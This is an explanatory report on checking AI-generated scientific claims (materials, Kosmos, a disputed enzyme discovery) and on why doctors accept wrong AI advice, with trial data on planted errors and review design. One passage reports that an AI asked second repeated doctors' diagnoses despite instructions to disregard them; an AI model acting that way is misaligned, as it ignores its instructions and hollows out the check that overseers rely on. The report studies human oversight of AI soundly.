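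Kosmos did best on the third, which concerned breast cancer cells. Of the two genes it proposed, one did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, was more strongly related to the cells' response than all but 39 (0.39%) of 10,000 random genes. Nusrat and Nusrat regard this result as well supported, but if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the whole dataset for strong relationships, it could have found dozens of other genes instead. The audit cannot settle the matter because it used the same data as Kosmos, but a test on new cell samples could.

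### Were the new materials new?

A dispute in materials science depended on both a rival explanation and an earlier discovery. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by an AI system called GNoME, and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The A-Lab planned its own recipes, mixed and heated the powders, and used software to identify what it had made.

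Chemists identify a powder by passing X-rays through it and comparing the resulting peaks with those a given crystal should produce. The A-Lab's software had done this automatically. In 2024, a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton checked each claimed success and concluded that none was a new material.

They criticized the automated fits as poor, which an experienced person can see by overlaying the measured and calculated patterns. Their other criticism required more knowledge of chemistry. GNoME and similar methods usually assume that each element sits in its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real furnace, two similar metals often end up scattered at random over the same positions. The scattered version can produce almost the same main peaks as the ordered one, and chemists may have known about it for decades.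 Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials of this kind.

Someone without training in solid-state chemistry could have searched a database for the predicted ordered crystal, found nothing, and reasonably concluded that it was new. A solid-state chemist would also know to search for the disordered version and to check the diffraction pattern for the faint extra peaks that usually indicate an ordered arrangement.

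Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but maintained that the paper had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do. The journal later published a correction. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A robot that makes a known compound from its own recipe has done something useful, but it has not discovered a new material.

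In a separate criticism of GNoME, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined its predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many looked like minor variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted structures. That is good evidence that the calculations can identify stable crystals, but a laboratory head would still want a chemist to judge which of the remaining predicted compounds are worth making.

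### The enzyme that two groups found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI model had made the discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. In some large viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for the enzyme lies beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for modern gene editing.

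Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and had them look for similar genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent then noticed the repeats.

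A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on these findings. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

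It helps to take the claims in this dispute one at a time, because they call for different evidence.

The pattern of repeats is the easiest part to check, because the genome of one of these viruses, MarsHill, has been public since 2021 and anyone with basic DNA sequence skills can look for them. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) explains that the 2021 paper had already identified the enzyme and suggested an associated RNA but, according to Anthropic's study, had not described the repeats or the partner gene.

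A thorough literature search would therefore have found the enzyme but not the whole system. Mestre knew about the rest from his own unpublished work. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", and he told Zimmer that his group had identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year earlier. Until the group publishes, or shows its dated records to someone neutral, outsiders cannot compare the two findings in detail. Consulting specialists before an announcement, as with open problems in mathematics, is sensible, but rivals may keep quiet. Anthropic did show a draft to Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

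It is harder to establish whether Claude found the system unaided. The Anthropic preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session logs show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising unusual repeats. The logs are evidence of how the agent worked in those sessions, but they cannot show what the model had learned in training.

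Anthropic also gave the DNA to seven of its models. Infobae reports that the four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time when the sequence was in the prompt. This makes it plausible that Claude needed no inside knowledge, although the same company trained all seven models. To rule out the possibility Mestre raised, someone independent would have to inspect the training data, which even an expert biologist cannot do from outside the company.

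The same test shows why raw data should come first. When the models received the DNA in files, along with analysis tools, one model detected the repeats only 32% of the time. In 39% of its attempts, it never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it could be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Yoon and colleagues report that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats, so the repeats are probably active, but this falls far short of showing that the enzyme edits genes. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the preliminary results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. An investor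 could have learned as much by asking any molecular biologist whether anyone had tested what the system does.

### What counts as a replication

The easiest way to replicate a result is to run the same AI system again, which takes only some computing. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate Kosmos runs may not reach the same discoveries, and that the direction Kosmos takes can depend on how someone words the objective. On the two hardest kinds of task that Ríos-García and colleagues set, the chance that an agent would succeed every time fell below 5% after four to six attempts. If repeated runs disagree, the checker has learned something important, but agreement is less informative because copies of one model tend to share mistakes.

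Checking the result against a second dataset is a better test, and it often takes little work. Kosmos had proposed that neurons in a brain region affected early by Alzheimer's disease lose flippases with age. Flippases are proteins that help keep a cell's outer surface in order, and losing them would make the neurons vulnerable because immune cells might mistake them for damaged cells and remove them. Scientists found the same decline in flippases, though smaller, in another research group's mouse data, and data from people with Alzheimer's showed a similar trend.

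This makes the decline more believable but adds much less support for the explanation, because none of these datasets show immune cells removing neurons for that reason. To test that, a neuroscientist would have to block the process in living tissue and see whether the neurons survive. A reviewer should ask which part of a claim was replicated, since reports often describe the whole claim as validated when someone has repeated only the part that was easy to measure.

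The enzyme dispute may also provide a replication. If Mestre's group and Anthropic's Claude found the repeats and the partner gene independently, two teams have seen the same pattern. If information passed from one to the other, the second finding adds much less evidence. Biologists who don't care who gets the credit therefore still have a reason to want the dispute resolved.

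## Why doctors and other reviewers accept wrong AI advice

A reviewer can accept an AI-suggested result even with the evidence against it in front of her. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors people make with computer aids often come from how they make decisions when unsure, rather than from laziness. They point out that how someone uses a computer's help depends on the details of the case, her own skill and how the aid works. The same careful doctor may therefore catch one wrong recommendation and accept another the same day.

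### What makes agreement likely

People pay less attention to a machine that is mostly right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for attention. A radiologist with a long list of scans and a phone that keeps ringing will take time from whatever seems safest to neglect, such as checking a program that has been right 200 times in a row. Up to a point, this is a sensible choice.

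Parasuraman and Manzey think attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias, and they treat the two as overlapping. This would explain how a doctor can overlook contrary evidence in a chart she has open. They also found automation bias in teams, so a second person may also miss the error.

Rare errors are easy to miss, even for a reviewer who intends to look for them. If an AI system is wrong in one report out of 20, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 reports will contain no errors. Careful reading almost always ends in agreement with the AI, so it feels like wasted effort. Missing an error often feels the same as reading a correct report, because nothing reveals the error at the time. A reviewer can therefore learn from experience that she doesn't need to check.

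The timing of the AI's advice matters too. A doctor who first reads "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) will look for signs of a clot and will probably find some, since breathlessness and a fast pulse fit many illnesses. Psychologists call this anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. The doctors deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

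Readers can mistake fluent reasoning for evidence. A chatbot that recommends a diagnosis usually lists the findings that support it. Each may be true, but the doctor may not notice that the list omits the one finding that doesn't fit. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which members of the public rated inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as highly as doctors' answers. There is less evidence about doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

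Asking the AI to explain its advice is an uncertain safeguard. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as intended. In some studies, though, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

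Agreeing with an AI takes much less work than disagreeing. A doctor can accept a recommendation with one click. To reject it, she has to work out a better answer, write down her reasons and perhaps defend them to a colleague, while other patients wait. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to check. Those outputs are often the ones for which a hospital most wants an expert's opinion.

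### A trial with planted errors

In the best-known experiment on doctors and chatbots, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so they should have been unusually well prepared.

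Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in short vignettes. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. The other 22 saw recommendations for the same patients, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors in both groups could ignore the recommendations and consult conventional sources. Three physicians, who didn't know which group each doctor was in, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

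| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Wrong advice lowered doctors' main scores in the trial by 14 points after statistical adjustment, the figure usually quoted, and by 11.6 points before it. The 14-point figure is easy to confuse with the raw gap in first-choice diagnoses, which was 14.4 points. The loss in the main score is substantial either way, but the adjustment widened the gap on both measures, and in a trial this small it is better to quote the raw figure alongside the adjusted one. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

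The average gap probably understates the effect of reading a planted error, because half of the vignettes in the second group had correct advice. If the whole gap came from the other half, it was about 23 points on those vignettes, or 28 after adjustment. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen an error.

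Every doctor in the planted-error trial had received AI training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It shows only that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training in general. Training may well help doctors get more out of a chatbot. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this line of research, mentions an earlier trial in which AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points.

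The same announcement wrongly describes the loss as relative to "unassisted physicians". The comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice, and that advice was correct. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. For example, if doctors without AI would have scored 78%, about seven of the 11.6 points would reflect the missing benefit and fewer than five would reflect harm. Nobody knows the real split, because no group worked without AI.

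### Is it the machine, or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor misled by a mislabelled blood test or a senior colleague's mistaken note would also score lower, and nobody would call that automation bias. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about Alzheimer's disease, cites a study that gives this view some support. Physicians in that study accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. A tendency to accept suggestions, whether or not they come from a machine, could explain the trial's result.

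A trial could separate the two explanations by varying the supposed source of the advice. Researchers would write one wrong recommendation for each vignette and show the same text to two groups of doctors, telling one group that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from an experienced colleague. Two more groups would see correct advice under the same two labels, and a fifth would get no advice. Each vignette would also need a finding that clearly counts against the wrong diagnosis, because otherwise following the advice would not be automation bias. The researchers would record whether the doctors had looked at that finding.

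Suppose the doctors with no advice scored 80%. If wrong advice reduced the score to 68% whether it was attributed to a colleague or an AI, the objection would be right, and the 12-point drop would be the effect of wrong information from any trusted source. If the score was 68% with the colleague's name and 60% with the AI label, the additional eight-point drop would be due to the AI label. Doctors might also be more suspicious of the AI than of the colleague.

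The objection seems correct about what the trial can prove. It matters less to a hospital that has already bought an AI system, because the patient suffers the same harm under either explanation, but which explanation is right does affect what the hospital should do. If the AI label is to blame, changing how the system presents its advice may help, whereas if doctors are too ready to accept any confident suggestion, the hospital has the same problem with referral letters and handover notes. A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests one possible remedy.

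### Doctors who watched the AI's labels fail

In the planted-error trial, the doctors never learned whether their diagnoses were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop following an AI system once patients' outcomes contradict it, in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 participants, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

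At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
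| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that a useless drug worked. This may be partly because the labels influenced which evidence they collected. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. The ratings for these patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

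That can't be the full explanation, because treated patients with the other label recovered just as often, yet the physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for them. Chance might have produced such a difference in one physician's ratings, but it should have averaged out over more than 100 physicians.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how closely their treatment choices followed its labels. The 2026 review of AI-assisted decisions, however, covered a larger set of studies and found that clinicians' trust in AI consistently predicted whether they accepted its advice. Even so, a reviewer saying she is sceptical of AI is weak evidence that she will notice when it fails.

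Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have behaved reasonably. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and hadn't been told whether the AI system was validated or experimental. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of how they prescribed, at least for the first few patients, but a weaker defence of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments were highly artificial, and the participants were online volunteers who said they were doctors.

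The same team had earlier run the task with members of the public, without presenting the labels as the work of an AI system, and found the same pattern. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because it suggests that a label can mislead people even when it isn't attributed to AI. It also suggests, discouragingly, that medical training may not protect doctors from this error, but the two studies differed in both participants and wording, so they don't allow a clean comparison of doctors with everyone else.

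### How much experience protects

Experiments that compare junior and senior doctors directly give a better idea of how much expertise helps. The most cited is a 2023 study of mammograms (breast X-rays) by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, and made the first ten correct to gain the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

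In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once without AI and once with it. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The last two columns below show how often readers rated those scans unremarkable.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI finding |
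|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammography experiment, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the least experienced radiologists and by 37 among the most experienced, a drop a little under 40% smaller. Even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. As in the planted-error trial, these drops are measured against accuracy with correct advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, makes this clear, but readers often assume that the roughly 80% accuracy with correct advice is what radiologists achieve alone. An AI product that was wrong in 30% of cases would also be unlikely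 to stay in use for long.

The brain-scan study did include unaided readings, and the false findings had no effect on the most experienced group's share. This is encouraging, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and readers of different skill might respond differently to a finding the AI missed.

Other studies mostly also find that wrong AI advice misleads less experienced people more. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* examined diagnoses of middle-ear infections, using a measure on which a value above 1 means that the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses. Medical students scored 1.4, and the figure declined with experience to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of practice. When the AI in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified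 radiographers.

Results in the wider literature are more mixed. An earlier version of the 2026 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, counted 11 studies of whether expertise changes how clinicians use AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices, and in the other seven there was no clear relationship. The 2026 version adds that more experienced clinicians trusted AI less as a group, but that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

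Trusting the AI less helps only if reviewers doubt it when it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But the professors rejected the AI's answer in only 26 cases and were right in 11 of them. The AI was usually right. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing its advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

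Experts also rejected correct AI advice in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI had agreed with it. Some apparent resistance to automation bias may therefore be a general reluctance to follow AI advice.

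Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce and somewhat more reassuring. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious diseases, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, a far better record than the radiologists had with fake AI advice, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell which notes physicians had written with a chatbot's help, which they take as evidence that the physicians were not copying its assessments. This doesn't establish that the physicians would have noticed a mistake, because they might have hardly used the chatbot.

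Experience does seem to protect reviewers from accepting wrong AI advice, but the studies are small, and the protection they found ranges from almost none to nearly complete. The mammography result is a good reason not to rely on experience. The protection looks strongest when specialists read images of a kind they know well. A medical degree alone, or a short course on AI, has not been enough. A hospital will probably catch more errors if its most senior doctor checks the AI system's output, but it doesn't yet know how many she will catch.

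### Why a good diagnostician may be a poor checker

How well a reviewer checks can matter a lot even when the AI system is quite accurate. Suppose the system writes 10,000 reports and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 85% of the errors leaves 75 wrong reports, or 0.75%. One who catches 30% leaves 350, or 3.5%, so nearly five times as many patients receive a wrong report.

A hospital might try to predict which figure applies from how well its doctors diagnose patients on their own. A doctor who is right in 85% of cases without help will catch about 85% of the AI's errors if three conditions hold, none of which is guaranteed: she works out every case before looking at the AI's answer, the AI's errors fall on cases that are no harder for her than others, and she keeps to her own diagnosis when it is correct.

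If she works through only 35% of the reports in this way and signs the others, she catches about 30% of the errors. She also catches about 30% if she studies every report but the AI's errors are mostly in unusual cases, where she would be right only 30% of the time. Or she may reach the right diagnosis in 425 of the 500 cases but give it up in 275 of them because the AI's explanation sounds better, which leaves 150 errors caught, again 30%. In all three situations, her overall accuracy without the AI is 85%.

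The brain-scan readers' performance without AI did not predict how they would respond to its false findings. When they read the same scans unaided, all three groups rated between 60% and 63% of them as unremarkable. With the false findings on the screen, the figures ranged from 23% to 63%. Accuracy with correct advice is also a poor guide. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists were within three points of each other when the advice was correct but further apart when it was wrong.

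A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct reports. If the one who catches 85% of errors wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct reports, she adds 285 new errors to the 75 she missed. The total, 360, is slightly more than the less attentive reviewer leaves if he never overturns a correct report. Both totals are still far below the 1,500 wrong reports expected from a doctor working alone who is right 85% of the time, so a weak check is not in itself a reason to stop using an accurate AI system.

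These two reviewers would be hard to tell apart in an ordinary audit. A random sample of 100 reports contains only about five AI errors. One reviewer would catch about four of them and the other would catch one or two, but with so few errors, chance could easily hide the difference.

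## Arranging a review that catches errors, and testing that it does

An ordinary audit may not show which reviewers catch an AI system's errors. A hospital or laboratory can still arrange the review so that errors are easier to catch, and then plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. It has to choose who reviews, whether they give their own answer before seeing the AI's, what they see alongside the AI's answer, how many cases they handle and who settles disagreements.

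### Who reviews

Experienced doctors are usually better at resisting wrong AI advice, but less experienced ones gain more from good advice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* compared radiologists in Singapore with and without AI. With AI, the share of cancers found rose from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents (doctors late in their specialist training) and from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents. Consultants improved only from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be chance.

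Even with AI, the residents found fewer cancers than the consultants did without it, so a hospital that replaced a consultant with a resident and an AI system would probably miss more cancers. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, the less experienced readers were also the ones who tended to change their first assessments when they had AI.

A hospital with few consultants could have them review the cases where a resident and the AI disagree, and those where an error would do the most harm. In the remaining cases, nobody would catch an error that the resident and the AI both made.

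### Whether reviewers answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on making people think before they accept AI advice. The researchers showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step designed to interrupt quick acceptance. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table covers only the meals the AI got wrong.

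| Condition | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing step | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals. Across all the meals, people using the AI picked the right ingredient about equally often with a forcing step (57%) and without one (56%), which suggests that the forcing steps also made them reject some correct suggestions. Both groups did better than people with no AI (42%).

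The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, even though one was just a 30-second wait. This weakens the case for elaborate procedures such as PAUSE, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Later results were mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

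In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people solve logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, some with its uncertain words highlighted, and some as hints without an answer. These changes tended to make people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on good advice. Only the reminder improved people's decisions about when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic puzzles.

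There is less evidence about doctors. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiologists who saw the AI's findings at the start with those who saw them only after making a provisional decision. The second group found the AI less useful, but that doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having doctors consult an AI before and after making their own diagnoses. The trial included 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to act as a colleague. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their diagnoses, gave them to the AI and then decided whether to revise them. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases.

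| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

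The trial can't show whether doctors catch more wrong advice by answering before or after they see the AI's answer, although its result seems to count against making them answer first. The researchers planted no errors and the AI was usually right, so being influenced by it mostly helped.

It also showed that an AI asked second may repeat the doctor's diagnoses, which makes its opinion of little use as a check. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. The AI repeated them even though the instructions told it to disregard the doctor's answer.

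It is therefore better for the doctor and the AI to answer separately. The doctor records her diagnosis, the AI analyses the same patient record without seeing her answer, and she then compares the two. This takes longer. Among doctors who followed the trial's instructions, those who answered first spent about a minute and a half more on each case.

Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's also has a risk. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's recommendation when it matched their own judgment. A doctor who has already written down a wrong diagnosis may therefore dismiss a correct one from the AI. I still expect separate answers to be worth the time where AI errors are dangerous and not very rare, though no trial has tested this directly.

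### What reviewers see beside the answer

A warning beside the AI's answer can help. In their follow-up to the planted-error trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation they could consult or ignore. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models from different families.

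The physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial is reported in a preprint, and the interval includes both very small and large benefits. The score combines results for correct and incorrect recommendations, so if the warnings made physicians reject some good advice, the benefit outweighed that loss.

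The trial can't show that the warnings made physicians think harder, because a red light also gave them the useful information that other AI models had flagged the recommendation as doubtful. And because the researchers had inserted the errors, the other models had a good chance of detecting them. If several models make the same mistake in practice, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that wants to use such lights should test what its doctors do in that situation.

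Explanations are a more common addition. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

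| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses usually accepted the first one even when it was wrong, so such a list is not a reliable safeguard. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can seem like a complete list, and that doctors then stop looking for others.

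The advantage of the step-by-step argument is less certain than the table suggests, because that group also received better advice. The AI was wrong for four of the 20 patients in that format and for seven in the ranked list. When the team looked only at patients for whom the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage. But that comparison left out many informative cases, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format.

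When the AI's diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if its step-by-step argument contained errors and 90.8% if it did not. They may have been judging the diagnosis more than the argument, although the research team thinks such arguments help doctors evaluate the AI's reasoning.

Explanations seem to work best when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. Anyone can trace a suggested path in a few seconds, but checking a page of medical reasoning may take as long as making the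 diagnosis.

It makes sense for an AI system to show the line in the patient's chart, the passage in the guideline or the part of the scan that supports its answer. A reviewer can open these quickly, but they won't reveal evidence that the AI left out. Asking the reviewer what counts against the answer may help uncover it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer.

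### Caseload and disagreements

None of these experiments assigned reviewers different caseloads, so a hospital has to set caseloads mostly from arithmetic and its own measurements. Doctors in the teammate trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case, which is five to six cases an hour. Checking a finished report may be quicker, but a reviewer who has two minutes per report won't work out many diagnoses herself.

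Spending longer on fewer reports is worthwhile only if the reviewer has a good way to choose them. Suppose she has six hours for 180 reports, enough to spend two minutes on each or ten minutes on each of 36. If she picks the 36 at random, they will contain about 20% of the errors, so even a perfect review of them would catch fewer errors than a two-minute check of every report that catches 30%. But if a second AI model flags 36 reports that contain 70% of the errors, and she catches 85% of those, she catches about 60% overall.

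A review also needs a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, a doctor is right in 85%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 765 cases, only the AI in 135, only the doctor in 85, and neither in 15. If the doctor always has the final say, 850 answers are right, compared with 900 if the AI does. If a third person decides the 220 cases where only one of them is right, and picks the right answer in 80% of those, the total rises to 941.

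She improves on the AI alone only if she picks correctly in more than 61% of those 220 cases (135 divided by 220). A more accurate AI is harder for people to improve on. If the AI were right 97% of the time, she would need to pick correctly in more than 85% of such cases.

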